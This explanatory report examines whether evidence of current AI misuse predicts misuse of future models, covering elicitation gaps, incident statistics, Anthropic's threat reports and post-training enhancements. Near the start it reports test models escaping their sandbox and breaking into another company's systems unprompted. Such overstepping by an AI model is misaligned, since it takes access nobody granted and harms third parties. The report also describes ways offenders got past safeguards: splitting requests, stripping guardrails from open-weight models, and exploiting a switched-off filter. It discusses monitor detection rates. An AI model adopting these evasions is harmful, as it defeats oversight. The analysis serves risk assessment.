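# Whether Evidence of AI Misuse Today Predicts Misuse of Future Models

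## What it means to project misuse evidence onto future models

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam messages misuses it, and so does an intruder who has a coding model search a company's network for weaknesses. The term excludes harm that a system causes unprompted. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an example. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although no attacker had told them to. The episode is still relevant to misuse because an attacker could ask a model to use the same skills.

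Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI models before they know how people will misuse them, and much of their evidence comes from existing models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Acting early can lock in measures that do not work, and acting late can leave society exposed. Projecting evidence about current models onto future ones is one way to cope with the delay.

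Suppose a developer tests a new model on a dangerous task, such as planning how to grow a virus, finds that it gives novices little help, and releases it. A legislator concludes from the result that the next model will be safe too, or that this one will still be safe in a year. Neither conclusion follows from the test alone, and the two can be wrong for different reasons.

Findings that AI gives little help with misuse usually come with conditions. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) concluded that current text-generating models provide relatively minimal uplift for fraud and cybercrime. Uplift means how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other means they already have, such as a search engine. The result depended heavily on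 safeguards, which are measures to stop harmful use, such as refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. The most useful answers came from two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can recall) after further training had removed their guardrails. Splitting a request into innocent-looking questions also drew out more help than stating a criminal purpose. Anyone who projects only the main conclusion onto future models is assuming that the safeguards will last, which is different from making an assumption about what the models can do.

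### What each kind of evidence observes

Misuse evidence is any information about how much AI helps people do harm. It comes from recorded incidents, controlled trials and capability tests.

An incident record shows that somebody tried to do harm with an AI system and that somebody else noticed. It is useful because the offenders and their aims are real, but it does not show what they would have managed without AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to say confidently whether a trend in cyberattacks comes from AI assistance or from something unrelated.

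Controlled trials address that problem by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have, for example, only the internet. They measure uplift directly, but only for the participants, task and model in the trial. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, explains that many tasks can't be neatly divided between the machine and the person, and that for those tasks only testing the two together gives a directly meaningful measure. For legal and ethical reasons, researchers tend to use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, so even a good trial requires a further inference about the actual weapon or attack.

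In a capability test, evaluators give the model tasks and score its performance. Companies rely on such tests in their safety frameworks to establish whether a model has any of a predetermined list of capabilities, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. The tests are cheaper to repeat than trials, but their scores can be too high or too low. A model may score too high because its training data contained the answers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that easy benchmarks may also suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. A model may score too low because it got stuck where a human partner would have helped it, or because the testers did not draw out its best performance.

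Even an accurate score measures only part of what it takes to cause harm. Harming the public often requires a chain of tasks, and AI may help with only a few of them. The missing parts can be materials, equipment or a means of distribution. CSIS therefore proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. Laboratory advice that is useless to a novice without a laboratory may be very useful to a trained team that has one. Evidence that a model gave "little help" applies to a particular actor, and a projection from it has to assume the same kind of actor or explain the change.

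### From a model to its successor, and from a test to better methods

What a model can do depends on how people use it. Capability elicitation is the set of methods people use after training to get a model's best performance on a task. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several: prompts that make the model break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Another is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model did in a test and how well it could do with better methods. This gap can be large. The institute cites research that likens the gains from elicitation to those from using five to twenty times more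 computing in training.

We can separate the legislator's two conclusions by writing C(model, methods) for what a model can do when people use a given set of methods. The developer measured C(old model, old methods). "The next model will be safe too" is a claim about C(new model, old methods), if the methods stay as they are. "This model will still be safe in a year" is a claim about C(old model, new methods). An attacker a year from now may have both a new model and new methods, and nobody could have measured C(new model, new methods) when the developer published its result.

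Changing only the method of evaluation can greatly raise a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who had taken the 5% as a property of the model would have badly underestimated how well it could do on the benchmark without further training. Success on these problems does not, however, amount to breaking into a defended company.

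People easily confuse the two projections because published scores mix them. If a laboratory tests last year's model with last year's scaffold and this year's model with this year's scaffold, the difference in scores reflects both the better model and the better methods. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions on certain tasks. According to the audit, a capability claim that leaves out the methods is really a claim about a testing configuration.

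The remedies also differ. A developer can test a successor before release and hold it back, but a model already in use can become more dangerous without a new release. What can be done then depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts it can monitor users, add filters or withdraw it, but these options are gone for an open-weight model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that better scaffolds or further training could make openly released models much more dangerous over time, and that a developer probably cannot replicate the entire research community's efforts in advance. It suggests forecasting these improvements and periodically rerunning the tests.

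Not every attacker can use the best existing method, though. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. Some methods require all three. For misuse, the relevant gap is between what testers achieved and what a given kind of attacker could achieve.

### Why a steady count of incidents can mislead

Incident counts add a further difficulty, because they depend on safeguards and detection as well as on what models can do. The following identity is an aid to exposition, with invented numbers:

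observed cases = attempts × share that get past safeguards × share that are feasible × share detected

Each share applies to what is left after the one before it. An attempt is feasible if the attacker, with the model's help, can carry it through. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts in a year, half get past the safeguards, 2% of those are feasible, and investigators detect half of the completed cases. Then

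1,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5.

Now let a better model, or better methods for the old one, raise the feasible share tenfold to 0.2, while stronger safeguards cut the share that gets past them to 0.05:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.

An attempt that gets through is now ten times as likely to succeed because capability has risen. But there were five cases in both years, so an analyst who sees only the count may conclude that nothing has changed.

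Actual harm has also stayed level, at ten completed cases a year, but only because the safeguards are working. If attackers learned to get past them as often as before, completed cases would rise to 100 a year and observed cases to 50, even if no model improved further. The table adds this case and one that misleads in the opposite direction.

| Situation | Past safeguards | Feasible | Detected | Completed cases | Observed cases |
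|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Higher capability, stronger safeguards | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Higher capability, safeguards fail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Starting point with full detection | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, investigators find every case, so the count doubles even though neither capability nor harm has changed. A reader could mistake the increase for a wave of AI-assisted crime. More attempts would also raise the count without any gain in capability.

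Trials and capability tests mainly help estimate the feasible share, while safeguard tests mainly help estimate the share that gets past safeguards. The factors also affect one another. More people will try an attack once word spreads that it works, so an analyst cannot safely change one factor and hold the others fixed.

### The assumptions behind "the test found nothing"

The legislator's reasoning rests on premises that safety claims often leave unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists them. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop AI development where developers cannot justify these premises, but the list is also useful to readers who would not go that far.

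For a model that already exists, evaluators think of ways in which it could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If they fail, they treat the model as safe to deploy. This works only if:

- the evaluators have foreseen the relevant threats;
- the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model which fails the proxy cannot succeed at the real task by some other path;
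- elicitation was adequate, so that a failure reflects the model and not the testers.

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could justify all of these for misuse, because they need only do better than human attackers. Evaluators can gain an advantage by working with versions of the model that have had no safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. It is also weakest against states, whose skills are hard to gauge from outside. In their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would miss important threats or fail to draw out what models could do.

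They therefore claim that tests give lower bounds on capability, not upper bounds. When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether another prompt, tool or round of training would have worked. METR (2024) had already made the practical point that many users try many approaches with a widely deployed model, and that it is hard to put a ceiling on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

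A skill shown in a benchmark may not carry over to a real attack, so a lower bound on test performance is not a lower bound on harm. Failures can still be useful evidence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute holds that weak performance on one step of a misuse task can strongly indicate that the model will do poorly on the whole task. That inference is reasonable when Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions hold, meaning that the step is unavoidable and the testers have tried hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation behind them.

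To assess models that do not exist yet, evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which are simpler skills they expect to appear before a dangerous one. For instance, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If the precursor is absent, the developer assumes that it can safely train a somewhat larger model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, beyond the earlier assumptions, this approach also requires that the precursor be necessary for the dangerous capability and that the gap between them be large enough for a scheduled test to fall in between. No one could rigorously justify either assumption in 2024. The dangerous capability may follow the precursor sooner than expected, before the next test. One underlying improvement may also produce both at once, and a new elicitation method could bring out both in a model that has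 already passed.

A developer that fails to predict a sudden jump in capability may still be able to prevent misuse, because thorough testing of the finished model can reveal the jump before release, provided that nobody has already stolen the model. Predicting the jump is harder. Barnett and Thiergart add that forecasters must track everything that feeds into capability, including data, algorithms and computing, and must know how those inputs turn into skills. Developers could help by reporting their inputs honestly. Confidence in the forecasts would require a record of successful ones, which did not exist when Barnett and Thiergart wrote, and there may not be many generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous.

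## How reports of real misuse are made and what they miss

Much of what the public knows about real misuse comes from the companies whose models people misuse. AI companies now regularly publish threat reports to try to show how they find and stop offenders, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). One long example is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training one model on another's answers without permission).

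Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". It picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, so the number of cases doesn't indicate the rate of misuse. Even a complete list of its findings would leave out many cases, because a case can drop out at every step between the attempt and its publication.

### From an attempt to a published case

A provider sees only the misuse that passes through its own service. If an offender uses a rival's model, only the rival has a record, and if the offender runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no AI company does. Several offenders in the September report combined models. A studio in China that ran a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude for the invented people who chatted with customers, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic could directly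 observe only the studio's use of Claude.

Some misuse of Claude leaves little record. Certain services offer zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store conversations, and a platform for virologists used one of these services to hide its requests. Other offenders used stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account, so the logs show their activity under the name of the key's rightful owner.

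Next, someone has to notice the misuse. In one of Anthropic's cases, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless) blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, and investigators followed up. In another, the outside group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off the company about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's staff found several weapons projects through internal investigations. All of these methods can miss harm that an offender spreads over many innocent-looking requests. The instructions behind the dating apps read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. A Russian buyer evading export controls asked for price quotes and supplier lists, and each request was mundane.

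Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitoring system in which Claude writes a short hidden assessment of a conversation after answering. Anthropic reported that on Fable 5, one of its strongest models, the system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages leave out any misuse the classifier missed. If the classifier hypothetically caught half of all misuse, the conversations caught by both systems would make up only 0.78 × 0.5 = 39% of the total. Outsiders cannot measure the classifier's actual share because, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, they have no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems.

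False alarms can also cause misuse to be missed. Business Today reports a false-positive rate of 1%. If this means that the system flags one harmless conversation in a hundred, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations it would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Analysts have to decide which flags deserve attention, so they may never fully investigate misuse that looks minor.

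Investigators must then decide whether the activity is misuse. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the biological cases "an incredibly nuanced situation", Capital FM reports. The company searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends. The report presents five biological case studies, but Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in them meant harm. Some of these cases may not count as misuse if the definition requires an aim to cause harm.

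The company also can't see what an operation does outside its platform. It can see someone write a hundred fake news articles, but it needs outside research to find out whether anybody read them.

Investigators group accounts into "cases" through attribution, which means working out who was responsible. Anthropic words many of its attributions cautiously. For example, it describes one espionage group as "consistent with" public reporting about a known Russian group, and says it could not verify a drone software team's claim of state funding. The total also depends on whether an analyst counts accounts, groups or victims. The drone team had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, while a single account held by a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

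The operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of being banned and soon had subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic may recognise a returning offender, miss him, or mistake him for somebody new, so the number of offenders remains uncertain after a ban. The company also changes its safeguards in response to what it finds, and *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions changes to training and to the standing instructions of models already in use. A fall in cases the following year could therefore mean that the changes worked or that offenders had learned to avoid the pattern that gave them away.

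Finally, the company chooses what to publish. In the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques, because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This caution is reasonable, but it prevents outside biologists from judging how dangerous the work was.

### Why the strongest models are almost absent

Nearly all the cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, appear in only one case, which involved distillation. This pattern has at least two explanations, so it is not necessarily good news about powerful models.

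The safeguards may have worked. Anthropic gave Fable stronger protection than earlier models, and the distillation case offers some support for the idea that this helped. Researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but gave up because of its safeguards. They switched to two less capable models, an older Opus model and one from a rival company, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

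Or offenders may have had too little time and access. The public cannot use the Mythos models. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, which describes its safety tests, in June 2026, so the model was generally available for less than a third of the period. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's disclosures, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions relatively low adoption of Fable 5. An operation that began using Fable in August might not have been discovered before the report appeared.

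Usage figures would help show whether low usage explains the absence of Fable cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators found 20 cases in 100 million Opus conversations. At the same rate, 5 million Fable conversations would produce one case on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37%, so finding none would be unremarkable. With 50 million Fable conversations, the average would be ten cases and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000, so something other than low usage would have to explain the absence.

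Little reported misuse of Fable could be due to safeguards, weak detection or a lack of interest among offenders. Records of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Many serious attempts that all ended in a refusal would suggest that safeguards were the cause, while very few attempts would suggest that offenders lacked access or interest. Anthropic could check detection by having testers carry out realistic misuse on Fable without warning the analysts, then counting how much of it the analysts found. The September report contains no such comparison.

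A projection depends a good deal on why cases are absent. If safeguards explain the absence, it will last only while they hold, and it is weak evidence about an equally capable open-weight model without them. If lack of time explains it, cases may follow even if neither the model nor its safeguards change.

### Eleven months without filters or logs

A provider can also fail to see traffic on its own systems. Anthropic disclosed an example in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The company first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts. Roughly 50,000 people used the platforms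 in that time and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that outside vendors had vetted these people, and that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer, whose job is to provoke a model into harmful answers.

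After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or harmful ends. According to The Next Web, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

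Before that review, a count of zero biological cases on these platforms was not evidence that misuse was absent, because the monitors would have reported zero however many people had misused the models. The review made the count useful as evidence, but only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

The gap also makes other reports of no misuse weaker evidence. An earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. After the discovery, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic. It also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were more likely than it had thought. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and adds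 that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. If someone told him they had beaten the filters, he would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them rather than found a clever prompt that got through.

A second incident fits his suspicion. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day.

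### How much a count of zero can prove

Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a count of zero. Suppose that an analyst examines n independent observations and that each has the same probability p of being a case of misuse. If detection is perfect, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

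p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if 300 observations contain no cases, the upper bound on the rate is 3/300, or 1%. Rates much above 1% fit the data poorly, but the result does not show that the rate is 1% or that it is zero.

Now suppose the analyst detects only one case in ten. The chance that an observation is a detected case is then 0.1 × p, and the bound applies to that product. At the bound, 0.1 × p ≈ 3/300, so p ≈ 10%, ten times as high as before. If the analyst detects one case in a hundred, the bound reaches 100%, so finding zero cases doesn't rule out any rate. During the contractor gap, the automatic monitors detected no cases at all, so no bound can be calculated.

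The rule also applies to the 30 red-teaming transcripts that Anthropic's staff sampled. If they drew the sample from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, finding no misuse gives an upper bound of about 3/30, or 10%, on the share of flagged transcripts that were real misuse. About 38 of the 378 could therefore have been real misuse without making the clean sample very surprising. An attacker could have entered through a red-teaming job, so these transcripts are a natural place to look for misuse. Nothing suggests that this happened, but reading all 378 would have settled the question for the flagged transcripts.

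One determined offender may send thousands of messages, so 133 million exchanges from 50,000 people are not 133 million independent observations. Counting people is safer, and gives an upper bound of 3/50,000, or 0.006%, if the review would have caught every offender. That corresponds to three offenders in a group of that size, or thirty if the review would have caught one in ten. This would be reassuring for petty fraud but not for biological weapons, where one competent offender may be enough to cause great harm.

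Even a low upper bound on the rate of misuse can also allow many cases as use grows. A rate of 1% means three cases among 300 people, but 10,000 among a million.

A bound calculated for one model doesn't carry over to a model with different abilities. Suppose 300 people tried a dangerous task with an old model and all got stuck at the same step. The bound on their success rate is 1%. A new model that can do this step might raise the rate to 40%, and the 300 failures would be no evidence against that, because they all happened with the old model. If another 3,000 people failed with the old model, its bound would fall to about 0.1%, but the new model's rate would still be unknown. To apply the result to the new model, an analyst needs a separate reason to believe that its users will get stuck too. The same is true of an old model with better tools, because p applies only to a particular combination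 of model, methods, users and safeguards.

### Why published cases can exaggerate the danger

Missed cases make misuse look rarer than it is, and the choice of which cases to publish can make it look more advanced. A team that looks for the most novel cases will find more extreme ones as it searches harder, even if offenders do not change. Suppose that one case in a thousand is exceptionally sophisticated. A team that examines 200 cases has an 18% chance of finding at least one of these, while a team that examines 2,000 has an 86% chance. If each team publishes its most striking find, the second team's report will probably look more alarming, and a reader could mistake a larger investigation for a rise in offenders' abilities.

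Published cases include both attempts and successes. In the same week as Anthropic's report, Google described a person who tried to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents from its Gemini model, Capital FM reports. The request is evidence of intent, but it does not show that the person could have followed the guide. Anthropic is fairly open about attempts that fail. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable response from real readers. The number of articles shows how much text AI can produce, but it is very weak evidence of how many people the articles persuaded.

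Even when an operation succeeds, it is unclear how much AI contributed. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar offenders working without AI. Its investigators see that one person did a great deal of work in a short time and infer that this would once have required a team. That may well be right for many of the intrusions, but the company also says the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, so some of the victims might have been attacked anyway.

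Missed cases mainly distort estimates of how often misuse happens, while the selection of cases distorts the picture of a typical case, so the two errors do not cancel out. A threat report can therefore be good evidence that somebody has used AI in a certain way but poor evidence of how common that use is.

AI companies may also have a commercial interest in reporting misuse. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs reports that they are accused of causing panic to show how powerful their models are. He quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. Anthropic's report appeared while the company was planning a stock-market listing, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026). A story about an alert team stopping spies from using a powerful model may appeal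 to investors as well as regulators. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use and because other developers can learn to recognise the same patterns.

The complaint about verification is stronger than the one about motive. A company that wanted only to look vigilant would have had little reason to reveal that a banned operator returned within days, or that its filters had been off for eleven months. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind for a similar reason, because the company disclosed embarrassing failures when it did not have to. But he would find the record only mildly encouraging if the published failures are representative, and bad news if the company has held back worse ones, and he notes that it redacted one incident in full. An outside auditor with access to the unpublished material could find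 out which is true. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out, according to The Next Web.

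## How techniques applied after training raise what a model can do

The offenders in threat reports used the methods available at the time, and methods keep improving. A post-training enhancement is a technique that improves a trained model without repeating its main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorted these techniques into five types and estimated how much each improved a model's capabilities. The models it surveyed, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the five types still describe what people do to existing models. Later tests have addressed some of the questions the survey left open.

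### Five types of enhancement

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To give it tools, developers usually fine-tune it (train it a little further) on examples of a tool in use. Software then runs the tool whenever the model writes a request for it. To make WebGPT, for instance, researchers recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

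Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. A user can add a few solved examples of the task, or show the reasoning in them so that the model reasons step by step before it answers (chain of thought). This requires no training, but the model has to read or write more text for each answer.

Scaffolds combine many calls to a model to complete one task. One scaffold, LATS, has the model propose several next steps, test them, reflect on what failed and search through the branching possibilities. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on a set of programming problems. The search went up to eight levels deep, with five candidates at each level and two calls to the model per candidate, so each problem took about 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times as much computing as a single call.

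Another technique is to have a model answer the same question many times and then select one of the answers. The simplest method is to take the most common answer. Another is to fine-tune a copy of the model as a verifier, which estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. It did better than a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

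Better data improves fine-tuning. Ordinary text-cleaning software often strips the symbols out of mathematical papers. Minerva's developers kept the symbols and trained an existing model further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text. Developers can also have a model write coding puzzles and solutions, then train it on the solutions that run correctly.

The table gives an example of each type from Davidson and colleagues' estimates. The one-time cost is the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the compute used for the original training. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement.

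| Type | Example | One-time cost | Computing per answer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | about 0.1% | unchanged | over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | none | up to 10 times | over 9 on some benchmarks |
| Scaffolds | LATS | none | about 80 times | over 10 on programming problems |
| Choice among answers | Verifier | about 0.05% | about 200 times | over 26 on maths problems |
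| Data | Minerva | about 10% | unchanged | over 67 on hard maths, about 5 on easier tests |

These costs leave out human labour, which can be considerable. One improved verifier needed 800,000 human judgments of single steps of reasoning.

### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test may not represent the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute, in four steps:

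1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 50% with a tool. If reaching 50% without the tool would have taken five times the training compute, the tool's gain is 5.

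Researchers rarely train a new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues instead looked for cases in which a small enhanced model had beaten a larger ordinary one. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more compute than GPT-3 to match it, which gives

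C′/C > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

Training Toolformer to use the tools took about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of its original training. But the gain varied widely by task. On other question-answering benchmarks, the largest model Toolformer beat had used only about seven times as much compute, and Toolformer's translations hardly improved even though it had a translation tool. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differed in design and training data, so tools may not explain all of Toolformer's lead.

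When no convenient larger model existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated C′ from a trend. The improved maths verifier raised scores by 8 points, and using 200 times more training compute had raised scores on the same test by 20 points. If scores rise by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20) ≈ 8 times the compute. Such estimates can be far off when the trend does not hold. The same method gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute for Minerva's data and majority voting on one maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

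Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This matters for misuse because far more people can afford to enhance an existing model than to train one like GPT-4, whose training compute they estimated at around $50 million. They concluded that a test of dangerous capabilities gives a lower bound on what a model could later do, and proposed a safety buffer to allow for later improvement.

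The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on may have reported the benchmarks on which a new technique did best. A high gain can also mean that extra training does little for a particular benchmark, so that matching an improvement of even a few points would take an enormous amount of training compute. For many scaffolds the gain is meaningless, because a bare model cannot browse the web or run code no matter how long its developers train it.

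The effect of combining enhancements is also unclear. Multiplying the gains for Toolformer, chain of thought and the verifier would give 20 × 9 × 26 = 4,680, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques to their programming model one at a time. Together these raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of them slightly lowered the score when added.

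Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Beyond the Model*, where they built up a scaffold for programming piece by piece. Better file tools raised one model's score by 4.6 points and specialised helper agents raised it by 5.9, but the full scaffold, with these and several other parts, raised it by only 7.4. One of the other parts, compressing the record of earlier work, lowered the score by 4.9 points when tried alone, probably because the model lost details that it needed later.

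### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Developers now train models to use some of the techniques that were applied after training in 2023. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so users no longer have to supply examples of step-by-step reasoning. If this trend extended to planning, tool use and checking, a scaffold would add less to each new model, and a developer's first test would come closer to the model's best performance. The evidence so far is mixed and varies by type of task.

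Hu and colleagues compared a minimal scaffold (recent papers often say "harness") with OpenCode, a full product, on ten models. On 300 tasks that involved repairing reported faults in existing software, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 (8 tasks) with the strongest. These differences are small enough that chance may account for some of the narrowing. OpenCode helped the mid-strength DeepSeek models most and the weakest and strongest very little. The weakest may have been unable to use a complicated scaffold, while the strongest could solve many of the problems without one.

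The pattern reversed on the more open-ended task of writing a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for the strongest Qwen model and 7.3 for the strongest DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers may have trained their models specifically on fault repair, a popular benchmark task, which would leave less for a scaffold to add there. If they are right, scaffolds will keep improving results on tasks that developers have not trained for, and breaking into an unfamiliar network is probably more like those tasks than like a standard repair.

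Comparing scores in points can also exaggerate how much the gap between scaffolds has narrowed, because a model that already solves most tasks has less room to improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores between 23.2% and 38.8% for the older GPT-4o with different scaffolds, and between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range shrinks from 15.6 points to 4.4, but the share of failures that the best scaffold removed, compared with the worst, fell much less, from about 20% for GPT-4o (15.6 of 76.8 points) to 16% for Opus (4.4 of 26.8). The Opus figures also mix two versions of the model, so part of their range may not come from scaffolds.

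Once a scaffold is reasonably good, more engineering may add little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons of models running in METR's own general scaffolds and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

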